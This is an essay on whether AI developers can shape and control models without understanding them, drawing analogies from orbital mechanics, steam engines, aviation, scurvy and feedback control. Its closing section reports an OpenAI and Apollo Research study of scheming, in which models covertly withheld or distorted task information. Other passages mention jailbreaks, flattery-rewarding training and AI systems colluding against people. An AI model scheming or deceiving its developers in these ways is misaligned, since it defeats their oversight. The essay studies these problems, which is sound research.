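A different argument is that developers may be able to predict what a model will do without knowing how it works. People predicted the positions of the planets for well over a thousand years before anyone knew why they moved.

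### Knowledge without force

The example of Mars shows that understanding something is not enough to control it. Hardly anyone in the debate about AI thinks it is enough, not even Yudkowsky and Soares. But the example doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary.

People can't apply enough force to change the orbit of Mars, but they can for a small enough body. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres wide that circles the asteroid Didymos. Engineers used Newton's laws to aim the craft at this target, 11 million kilometres from Earth. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kilograms and hit the moon head-on at about 6.1 kilometres a second. The impact slowed Dimorphos slightly, so it dropped into a tighter orbit that took 33 minutes less than the previous 11 hours 55 minutes.

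We can use the same theory to calculate what it would take to change the length of Earth's year. On a nearly circular orbit, a small push along the direction of travel changes the time an orbit takes by three times the percentage by which it changes the speed. Making the year one second longer would require speeding Earth up by about 0.3 millimetres a second. Earth is so heavy that this would take roughly 500 trillion spacecraft like DART, all hitting it from behind.

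Even with Dimorphos, NASA's knowledge was incomplete. If the moon had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit should have become about 7 minutes shorter. But the crash also threw out a lot of rock, and the recoil gave the moon an extra push. Nobody could predict how large this push would be, because nobody knew exactly what the moon was made of. The mission still succeeded because it needed to change the orbit by only 73 seconds. The same knowledge would not have been enough for a narrower target, such as a change of between 5 and 10 minutes.

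Control therefore requires a means of acting and some knowledge of what the action will do. AI developers are in almost the opposite position to astronomers. They can change any weight in a model, but they seldom know which changes would produce the behaviour they want, so they use gradient descent to find them. If the changes it finds work well enough, developers may not need to know more. If not, they lack knowledge rather than the ability to change the model, and the example of Mars gives them no reason to think that more knowledge would be useless.

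Planets are also unusual because they don't respond to what people think about them. Behavioral Scientist's *Social Science, Ideology, Culture, & History* contrasts them with people, using an example from the psychologist Kenneth Gergen. Stanley Milgram had found that many people would obey an authority who told them to hurt someone, and Gergen worried that hearing about this study might change how people responded to authority. Language models may be more like people in this respect. Their training text can include papers about how researchers test models for deception, so publishing a finding about one model might help make it untrue of its successors.

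### A thousand years of good forecasts

Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after about 18 years and 11 days, and could use this cycle to predict when the next ones might happen. Around the year 150, the Alexandrian astronomer Ptolemy built a much more general system. In it, each planet moved around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle centred near Earth. By choosing the sizes and speeds of the circles, he could reproduce the planets' movements, including the way Mars sometimes appears to go backwards.

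This is similar to fitting a model to data, and *Retuning the Heavens*, published by the software company Enthought, treats ancient astronomy as one of the first machine learning models. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the comparison to warn that networks trained on recordings of brain activity may predict that activity well while scientists understand neither the brain nor the network.

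Ptolemy's model of the Moon shows that a false model can make good predictions. It combined circular motions to predict the Moon's direction fairly accurately, but it also implied that the Moon's distance from Earth varied between about 33 and 64 times Earth's radius. The Moon should therefore have sometimes looked almost twice as wide as at other times, and anyone could see that it didn't. The model was reliable only for the Moon's direction, because astronomers had adjusted the circular motions to match that alone.

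The Transmitter writes that predictions "barely improved" when Newton replaced Ptolemy's system. This leaves out Johannes Kepler, who came between them. In the 1590s, the best tables could misplace Mars by up to five degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's precise observations and abandoned one promising theory because it was off by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. He eventually found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His tables of 1627 were usually right to within a few arcminutes. Kepler wrongly suspected that something like magnetism moved the planets, but his ellipses still predicted their positions accurately.

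The historical argument is stronger than The Transmitter's version suggests, because the greatest improvement in accuracy came before anyone had the right explanation. Good predictions are also useful without control. A sailor who knows when the tide will turn can sail at the right time, and a developer who could predict when a model would fail might avoid using it then.

### What Newton's law adds

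Kepler also found a rule that connects a planet's distance from the Sun with the length of its year. If T is the year in Earth years and a is the planet's average distance in units of Earth's distance, then

T² = a³

For Mars, a is 1.524, so a³ is 3.54 and T is 1.88 years, which is correct. Newton derived a more general version from his laws of motion and gravity:

T² = 4π²a³ / GM

Here M is the mass of the Sun and G is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. This version leaves out the planet's own mass because it has so little effect. For planets around the Sun, the two formulas give the same answers. But if the Sun's mass were twice as large, Newton's formula would give a planet at Earth's distance an orbit of 1/√2 of a year, or about 258 days. Kepler's formula would still give one year because it doesn't include the Sun's mass.

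The answer depends on what one changes. In the example, Earth keeps its distance, so it has to be moving faster than it does now. If the Sun's mass instead doubled overnight, Earth would at first keep its present speed, which would be too slow for its old orbit. It would fall into an ellipse that brought it as close as a third of its present distance from the Sun, and its year would shrink to 0.38 of its present length. Newton's laws cover both cases, and nobody could get this interventional knowledge by fitting a curve to the planets' past positions alone.

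Nobody has ever doubled the Sun's mass, but other bodies have different masses, and Kepler's formula fails for orbits around them. Jupiter's moon Io orbits Jupiter at 0.0028 times Earth's distance from the Sun. For that distance, T² = a³ gives a period of about an hour and twenty minutes, but Io actually takes more than 42 hours. The actual period is about 32 times as long, and 32 is roughly the square root of 1,047, the ratio of the Sun's mass to Jupiter's.

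Newton could also compare the Moon with a falling apple. The Moon is about 60 times as far from Earth's centre as the apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards Earth should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's, or 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration calculated from its orbit.

An astronomer with enough data on different moons and planets might have found how the orbital period T depends on the central mass M by fitting a formula, without any theory of force. So Kepler's rule fails mainly because it was based on bodies orbiting a single mass. Data from a wider range of cases can supply some of the knowledge people usually expect from theory.

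Newton's theory was also incomplete. He could say how strongly the Sun pulled on a planet, but not how it did so across empty space, and in 1713 he wrote that he would not invent hypotheses about it. His theory gives a mechanism for the solar system, because it describes how the Sun and planets act on one another, but it gives no mechanism for gravity itself. People have still used it to send spacecraft to other planets, so Newton's success seems a poor reason to conclude that people must understand a system at every level.

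### Neptune and Mercury

Newton's theory was most impressive when it predicted things astronomers had not yet observed. By the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from its predicted path. Astronomers could have fitted a correction to the observations and gone on predicting Uranus quite well. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier instead assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used Newton's laws to calculate its position. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin searched there and found Neptune the same night, less than a degree away. Le Verrier was partly lucky, because he had placed the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun, but a correction to the orbit of Uranus would not have given astronomers any position to search.

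Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury. The planet's elliptical orbit slowly turns around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on it, but it turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than their pull can explain. That excess would take more than 8,000 years to add up to two Moon widths. Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, close to the Sun, which people called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist.

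Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with his general theory of relativity. The theory predicts that on each orbit the ellipse turns by an extra angle of

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where c is the speed of light and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43.

Le Verrier could not tell from Newton's theory that one of the unseen planets he proposed, Neptune, was real and the other, Vulcan, was not. A theory can hold far beyond the cases it came from and still fail somewhere, with no sign of where. An accurate account of a model's internals would probably extend what developers could predict, but they would still have to check the predictions. Astronomers could tolerate the error in Mercury's predicted motion, 43 arcseconds per century, for some fifty years because it did no harm.

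### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in simulated sequences of orbital positions. The model had 109 million weights, and the training data contained 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

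The researchers then gave the network a new task. They trained it a little more on the orbits of our own solar system, with the true force of gravity at 1% of the points, and asked it for the force at the others. Its answers were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned

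F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

For another sample, the search program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. The search program did not cause this failure, because it found Newton's law every time when Vafa and colleagues gave it predictions from a simple method that had the true positions, speeds and masses.

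The network's answers clearly did not follow one rule across all solar systems, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a collection of rules of thumb. The cosine of a cosine came from a program that has to fit some formula even to erratic numbers, so it doesn't show what the network was calculating. The Transmitter concludes that such a network could predict points of light in the sky but "could never send a rocket to the moon". That seems right about this network, because its training data included no engine firings. A network trained on thousands of recorded rocket flights might do better, whether or not it learned Newton's law.

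Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor, although the models could presumably have recited Newton's law. This was a small test of models from 2025, and newer ones might recognise the numbers as forces.

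The results for the board game Othello suggest why this happens. The researchers took networks that had learned to predict the next move and trained them to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The networks often got the board wrong, but in a way that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training a network only to predict moves does little to make it keep track of anything that doesn't affect them. But learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. A transformer first trained this way could learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

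### Kepler's laws instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it had only partly learned this, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot work out distances is unlikely to find the gravitational force, which depends on them.

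They therefore trained new networks that received positions as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. With a hundred, a probe reading the network's activations scored about 0.998 out of 1 for the size and shape of the planet's ellipse but only about 0.9 for the force, so the network was more like Kepler. With just two, the probe scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse, so the network was more like Newton.

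It is easy to see why two positions lead to Newton. Over a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM is 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its last two positions along one axis were 0.980 and 1. With no force acting on it, it would move to 1.020. Gravity gives it an acceleration of −1, which changes the position by −0.04, to 0.980, the planet's actual next position. Two points don't determine an ellipse unless one knows how gravity works, so the network has to find the acceleration some other way.

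In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (February 2026), Liu summed up the result by saying that transformers learn Kepler's laws instead. He thinks it is wrong to say that such a network has no model of the world. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several different models may fit equally well when there is only one task. This defence is reasonable for networks with a long context, but less convincing for the one that Vafa and colleagues trained, because the Keplerian networks were new and the original had no good map of space in which to represent an elliptical orbit.

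The Keplerian networks also made better predictions than the Newtonian ones, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the ones that represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents the underlying law could predict well in situations radically unlike its training.

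Their own simulations gave the Sun the same mass every time, so even the Newtonian network had no way to learn what doubling that mass would do. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses works for planets but not for chaotic systems, where Newton's laws still apply. Newton himself could draw on the motion of moons and falling apples as well as planets. Language models train on far more varied data than either team's networks did, so they may be more likely to learn general rules, but we can't tell from the orbit experiments whether they do.

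Vafa and colleagues gave their network a new task and examined its answers, a behavioural method that revealed a weakness its almost perfect prediction score had hidden. They did not look inside the network, but they could recognise the answers as wrong only because they already knew the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues did look inside, and they acknowledge that their probes also required them to know what to look for. A developer who wants to find out what a model has learned about honesty has no equivalent of Newton's formula to compare it with.

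## Whether engineering succeeds without theory

Engineers have often had to work without anything like Newton's formula. Whether machine learning can do the same became a public dispute in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a speech accepting an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht that machine learning had become "alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He accepted that the methods worked, but complained that researchers relied on a growing collection of tricks without knowing why some succeeded and others failed. François Chollet, another Google researcher, agreed that researchers depended on "folklore and magic spells", according to MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018).

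In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only when it starts to matter in practice. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. LeCun likened complaints that theory hadn't caught up to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked well, because nobody could prove that training would converge.

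In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemy was useful because it sped researchers up and fixed immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about the small building blocks of networks, so that newcomers could learn what a few experts knew by instinct. He said he wasn't asking for "math for math's sake". Much of what he wanted is interventional knowledge, so he and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" implied.

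One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a method that makes training faster and more stable by rescaling the activations inside a network. Its inventors thought it worked because it kept the inputs to each layer steady while the earlier layers were changing. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this by adding random noise after the rescaling, with a different pattern at every step. The inputs were less steady than in a network without the method, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The same noise stopped a network without the method from training at all. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation works because it makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that a slope calculated at one point remains a good guide over a longer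 step.

By then most deep learning models used batch normalisation, and it worked even though researchers had believed the wrong explanation for it. But that explanation would have misled anyone who tried to improve the method by making the inputs steadier still. Little has changed since. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers found most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

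### Steam engines and their boilers

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. LeCun is right about the order of events. But James Watt, who greatly improved the engine in between, understood it well. While repairing a small Newcomen engine in the 1760s, he measured how much steam it used and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled with water at every stroke. He added a separate chamber for condensing the steam so that the cylinder could stay hot.

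Watt lacked a theory of heat, but he understood his engine's mechanism and could have explained what each valve was for. Nobody has that kind of understanding of a large language model. Watt's success shows that people can build a machine before they have the deeper theory, but not that they can do without knowing how its parts work.

Carnot complained that attempts to improve steam engines were still directed almost by chance. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains, he showed that an engine needs a difference in temperature, and that in an ideal engine the ratio of work to heat depends only on the temperatures. Later physicists expressed this as

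greatest possible efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. With the boiler at 180°C, it is 31%. Watt's engines achieved only a few per cent. Trial and error could find improvements, but the theory also showed how much room for improvement there was. It told engineers that a hotter boiler would raise the limit and that replacing steam with some other vapour would not. Carnot worked this out while believing that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine without being used up. The physicist Rudolf Clausius later corrected that mistake and used Carnot's principle to define entropy.

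Hotter steam also meant higher pressure, which burst some boilers. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), describes an explosion at Greenwich in September 1803. While the boy trained to run the engine was away catching eels, a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Engineers added more valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. They were learning a lot about how steam behaved in the cylinder, but much less about how corrosion weakened a boiler or how pressure built up inside it.

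Carnot's formula did not help prevent boiler explosions, because it does not cover the strength of iron. In the 1830s, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia gained more useful knowledge by experimenting on boilers, some of which they burst on purpose. They found that crews often got false readings from the taps they used to check the water level. In 1852 the United States introduced compulsory inspections, pressure tests and licences for steamboat engineers, and deaths from explosions fell.

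The theory that Simon and colleagues expect, which they call "learning mechanics", could have the same limitation as Carnot's. It would mostly predict broad statistics of training, forecasting the average case accurately without guaranteeing anything about the worst case. It might therefore make training much more efficient without showing when a particular model will do something disastrous. But they also want it to provide a foundation for safety work, partly by supporting research into models' internals.

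### The Wright brothers' measurements

When Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew in December 1903, physicists were only beginning to work out why a wing produces lift. The brothers relied on a formula that engineers had used for years:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is the same for every wing in ordinary air. The accepted value of k was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. But their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a six-foot wooden wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings in it, on balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They also concluded from their glider flights that k was only about 0.0033.

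The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles an hour, with C at 0.5, the formula gives 757 pounds of lift with the new value of k and 1,148 with the old one. The machine and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, so someone who trusted the old value might have built wings far too small.

The Wrights could not have explained how air flowing round a wing holds it up. But they had measured how lift changed over a wide range of wing shapes and angles, and this interventional knowledge was enough for them to design wings that nobody had flown. They designed their propellers the same way, by treating each blade as a wing moving in a circle.

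Wind tunnel tests alone were not enough for some later designers, because air flows differently round a small wing in a slow wind than round a large one at full speed. Thin wings did better in the early tunnels, which is one reason so many aircraft of the First World War had them. A larger and faster tunnel at Göttingen in Germany then showed that thick wings, which can also be stronger, worked very well at full size. The earlier measurements were correct for small wings, but nothing in them showed that they would not apply to large ones.

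AI developers also measure small models before they build large ones. According to Simon and colleagues, developers already use the resulting trends to decide how to allocate computing power and to choose some training settings. But these trends mostly predict a model's average error, not when it will fail.

### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

In 1747 James Lind, a ship's surgeon in the Royal Navy, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one of them was fit for duty within six days. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

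Nobody knew which ingredient in lemon juice prevented scurvy, and many people thought it was the acid. In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which were at least as acidic and came from British colonies. The lime juice had only about a quarter of the lemon juice's power to prevent scurvy, and exposure to air and copper pipes destroyed much of that. The navy didn't notice, because steamships had made voyages shorter and most sailors got home before they could fall ill.

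A British expedition to the Arctic in 1875 took lime juice and got scurvy anyway. Doctors began to doubt that citrus fruit had ever prevented scurvy. By the time Robert Falcon Scott went to the Antarctic in 1901, many of them blamed the disease on poisons in badly preserved meat. This theory fitted some of the evidence, because explorers who ate fresh seal stayed healthy, but they did so because fresh meat contains a little vitamin C.

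Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports the view that reliable shaping requires understanding. The cure had worked on many ships for decades, then failed after a change that looked harmless. The navy's earlier success had depended on lemons, and steam power kept the failure from showing in the years after the change. Developers who change one ingredient of a training method that has worked well could make the same mistake, and too short a test would not reveal it.

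But the navy could have avoided its mistake just by knowing which ingredient mattered, or even by repeating Lind's trial with limes on men who were already ill. That is roughly how researchers recovered the cure. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed something like scurvy. They were lucky to choose guinea pigs, since most animals make their own vitamin C. Other researchers could then compare foods, and by 1918 had shown that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice. Chemists didn't isolate vitamin C until about 1930, and only later worked out what it does in the body.

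Nobody is trying to make boilers, wings or lemons fail, which makes them easier to deal with than some problems in AI. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory. A cipher that had resisted every codebreaker its inventor knew could still be broken by the next one. People who try to jailbreak a model also look for cases its developers didn't test, so a good track record may be weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for a boiler or a wing.

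### Correcting errors without a model

In 1788 Watt fitted one of his engines with a governor. Two spinning balls rose as the engine sped up, partly closing the steam valve, and sank as it slowed, opening the valve again. This kept the engine at a fairly steady speed, although nobody had calculated how its load would vary. James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical theory of governors 80 years later. The governor corrected changes in speed as they happened, and this kind of feedback can replace a good deal of understanding.

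Suppose a heater warms a room. Its setting is u, and the temperature y is

y = bu + d

where b is the number of degrees that each unit of heat adds, and d is the temperature the room would have without the heater. The person in charge of the heater knows neither number. They want the temperature to be r, so they measure the error, e = r − y, and change the setting by a fixed multiple of it:

u ← u + k(r − y)

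The next error is then

r − b(u + ke) − d = (r − bu − d) − kbe = (1 − kb)e

So each step multiplies the error by 1 − kb, and d no longer appears. If b is 2, d is 5, r is 20, k is 0.25 and the heater starts at u = 0, the room starts at 5 degrees and the error is 15. Each step halves the error, to 7.5 and then 3.75, so u approaches 7.5 and the room approaches 20 degrees. If an open window lowers d, the same rule turns the heater up without anyone having to know about the window.

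The rule can fail with a more powerful heater. If b is 10, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. An error of 15 becomes −22.5, then 33.75, and the room swings further each time between too cold and too hot. For the error to shrink, kb must lie between 0 and 2. The designer therefore needs to know the sign of b and roughly how large it could be, but not its actual value. If b is certainly positive and no greater than 10, then k = 0.1 is safe. However, a k chosen to be safe for every possible b may correct the error more slowly than one chosen for the actual b. If b is 2, removing 99% of the error takes 21 steps when k is 0.1, compared with 7 when k is 0.25.

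Getting the sign of b wrong is worse, because every correction then increases the error. If b is −2 and k is 0.25, the error grows by half at each step. The managers of the Haifa day-care centres were in a similar position when their small fines increased lateness. The sign of b can depend on how large the fine already is, so a manager who responded by adding another shekel or two each week could have kept increasing lateness for some time before the fine was large enough to deter anyone.

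Gradient descent is the same kind of process. In the toy model y = wx, the step size times x², which corresponds to kb, was 0.4, so each step left 60% of the error. The algorithm recalculates every slope at each step, so it gets the sign right without the developer knowing it. This is a large part of why developers can train networks they don't understand.

Feedback can correct only the errors it measures. Suppose the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. The rule adjusts the heater until the thermometer shows 20, and the room settles at 17. A larger k would only get the room to the wrong temperature faster, and waiting longer would not help. Because the display shows the target temperature, discovering the error takes a second thermometer with different faults. A reward that overrates flattery has the same problem, and more training will only bring a model closer to what the reward measures.

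Feedback also corrects an error only after it has occurred, which is acceptable for a cold room but not for a boiler that bursts the first time the pressure is too high. And it works only while it is running. If someone fixes the heater's setting at 7.5 and the weather then warms the room by 4 degrees, the temperature rises to 24 and stays there. Today's language models are mostly like the fixed heater once people start using them, since their weights no longer change. Developers can collect complaints and train the model again, but between training runs its behaviour in new circumstances depends on what the earlier corrections happened to produce.

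### Kennaway's thermostat

Richard Kennaway made the philosophical case for this kind of control in *Without Models*, a 2009 essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that engineers can build a controller that uses a model of the thing it controls to predict what will work, but that they don't have to. He thought that almost everyone who first meets a control system wrongly assumes it must contain such a model. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and follows a rule, without detecting that the sun has come out. A car's cruise control does the same with speed, without sensing the slope of the road or the wind.

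Kennaway gave an example that anyone can try. The user moves a mouse to keep a drifting mark in place on a screen, while the computer adds a disturbance to the mouse's position. When Kennaway did this, the correlation between his movements and the disturbance was −0.987, although he could see only the mark. He also simulated a six-legged robot, run by 44 simple controllers, that walked over uneven ground and kept its balance in a wind it could not sense. People who watched it go round a hill to reach food often thought it had planned the route, but it had no information about the hill.

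Many readers objected that even if a thermostat has no model, its designer does, since somebody had to know that the heating should come on when the room is cold. Kennaway agreed, but said that this knowledge was in the designer's head and that the thermostat worked without it. Others said that a controller contains an implicit model, since people choose its settings to suit the system it controls. One argued that adjusting a device often enough, in enough different situations, builds a lot of information about the world into it. Kennaway replied that people talk about an "implicit model" when they expect to find a model and there isn't one.

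Much of this dispute is about terminology. For AI, how much someone must know matters more than where the knowledge is held. The designer of a thermostat has to know that a heater raises the temperature, some limit on the heater's power, and whether the thermometer is reliable. That is far less than a theory of heat, but the device fails if the designer's assumptions are wrong. One reader remembered a van whose cruise control couldn't hold its speed on steep hills.

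Engineers also use prediction when feedback is too slow. In a chemical plant, they may measure a change in the incoming materials, predict its effect on the product, and adjust the process before that effect occurs. Another commenter pointed out that the eye seems to follow a moving object partly by predicting where it will go. Kennaway's critics therefore showed that better control sometimes requires a model, even though he had shown that control doesn't always need one.

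### Whether a good regulator must be a model

A well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, seems to contradict Kennaway. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If the title were literally true, anything that controls an AI well would have to contain a model of the AI.

The theorem concerns a system that can be in various states and a regulator that can take various actions. Each combination of a state and an action leads to a particular outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

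H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each outcome. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and larger when the probability is spread more evenly over many outcomes. For two outcomes, it is 0.97 bits at 60% and 40%, and 0.88 bits at 70% and 30%.

Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in different ways at different times, and so produces two different outcomes. If it always produced whichever outcome was more common overall, the outcome probabilities would become more uneven and their entropy would fall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing between them at random has no benefit, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Its action is then a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

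The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the outcome is the state plus the action, and the states are 1, 2 and 3, a regulator that always gets an outcome of 0 must respond with −1, −2 and −3. Its actions mirror the states, so it seems fair to call it a model. But if the outcome is the state multiplied by the action, the regulator can respond with 0 every time. It is then a perfect regulator, and it satisfies the theorem because a constant action is still a function of the state, but nobody could learn anything about the system by studying the regulator.

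The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the state directly, whereas a thermostat responds only once the room is too cold. A thermostat therefore isn't the best possible regulator in the theorem's sense, so it can lack a model without being a counterexample. The theorem also judges regulators by low entropy rather than by good results, so a heater that kept a room at exactly 50 degrees would get a perfect score even though the room would be uncomfortable.

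In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a stronger version, in which the regulator receives information about the system and must store a summary of it before being given one of many possible tasks. To do as well as possible on all of them, the regulator must keep in its summary everything the information revealed about the system's state, and such a summary deserves to be called a model. A thermostat has a single task from the beginning, so it doesn't need a model. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks only to predict orbits, since training on one task put little pressure on the networks to learn the law of gravity.

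### A model of the disturbance

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more useful result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to remove the resulting error completely and keep doing so when the system changes slightly. They proved this for linear systems, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes.

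The rule for the heater shows what this means. When the error is zero, the rule leaves u where it is, so the controller remembers its last setting. That memory corresponds to a disturbance that stays where it is, and it is why the rule can remove the effect of any constant d. Now suppose that the weather warms the room by 1 degree at every step. The next error becomes

(1 − kb)e − 1

With b at 2 and k at 0.25, this settles at −2. The controller keeps lagging behind the weather, so the room stays at 22 degrees and never reaches 20. To fix this, the controller can also store a second value, the rate at which it has been turning the heater down. If it uses the error to adjust this rate as well, and the adjustments are small enough, the error disappears.

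So simple feedback does contain a kind of model, but of how the outside world changes rather than how the heater works. The principle doesn't support the claim that developers must understand the inside of a network to correct it. It does suggest that a method built for steady conditions will lag when conditions keep changing. If people keep inventing new jailbreaks, a developer who blocks each one after it appears may always be a few behind, however well each correction works.

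### The case for formal control theory

Engineers who use feedback in aircraft and power stations try to prove that the system will stay within safe limits, instead of relying on trial and error. Elija Perrier argues in *Out of Control* (2025) that alignment research should do the same. He complains that most of its results are observations about particular models, so they are hard to compare and there is little reason to expect them to hold for other models.

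In the heater example, if y = bu + d, and b is positive and no greater than 10, then k = 0.1 provably works for every possible value of b, including values nobody has tried. The proof requires no knowledge of what is inside the heater, so it is a counterexample to the claim that people can never verify conclusions about untested situations without mechanistic understanding. But it depends on the form of the equation and the limits on b, and someone needs good reasons to believe both.

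Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from computer chips at the bottom, through training and behaviour, to government at the top. He wants researchers to state which layer each safety method acts on and how it affects the other layers. For example, bad training data could undermine a good filter on the model's answers. He also suggests using game theory to study how AI systems interact, including whether they would do better by working together against people and how new rules could change that.

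His worked example covers two layers. Each training step changes the model's weights, with some random noise, and a safety score is a weighted sum of those weights, also with some noise. Standard formulas then give the best correction at each step and the best estimate of the weights from the scores. But the example assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved, because the developer knows the ideal weights and how much each weight contributes to the score. A developer who knew the ideal weights could load them directly into the network. In a real network, the effect of one weight also depends on the others, as it did in the toy model y = vwx.

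Perrier considers several objections, including that networks with billions of weights are too complex for control theory and that the calculations would take too long. He answers that engineers have methods for systems they know only roughly, and that an approximate model can still provide useful limits. This is true of many systems, but to use such methods, engineers usually need to know how wrong the approximation could be.

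Another objection is that a system given a precise objective may exploit the difference between that objective and what people want. Perrier replies that every method that optimises something has this problem, and that designers can plan for the worst case. If the thermometer is never wrong by more than 3 degrees in either direction, the designer can plan for the worst case and promise that the room will settle between 17 and 23 degrees. Without a known limit on the error, the designer can't promise any range. Human judgements of a model's answers are closer to this second case, especially when the judges can't check the work.

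Others prefer to look inside models, or to release them gradually and correct what goes wrong. Perrier would keep both approaches and add rules for when and how developers should make corrections. He hopes interpretability will help identify the quantities that a formal model should track, so his proposal, though based on control theory, still needs some understanding of how AI systems work. An engineer can find the limit on b from the maximum power printed on the heater, but nobody can yet give a comparable figure for how far an unfamiliar prompt could change what a language model does.

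## What training on behaviour has achieved, and how far tests can confirm it

Developers can, however, measure how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after training. Some of the clearest figures come from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The study examined scheming, or pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a stand-in for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

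OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers trained versions of the models o3 and o4-mini to read a short specification and reason about it before acting. The specification prohibited covert actions and required the model to refuse a task and report the problem if it could not follow the rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Different researchers built the tests, which covered more than 180 environments unlike those used in training, so the results are evidence that the change carried over to new situations, although a few serious failures remained.

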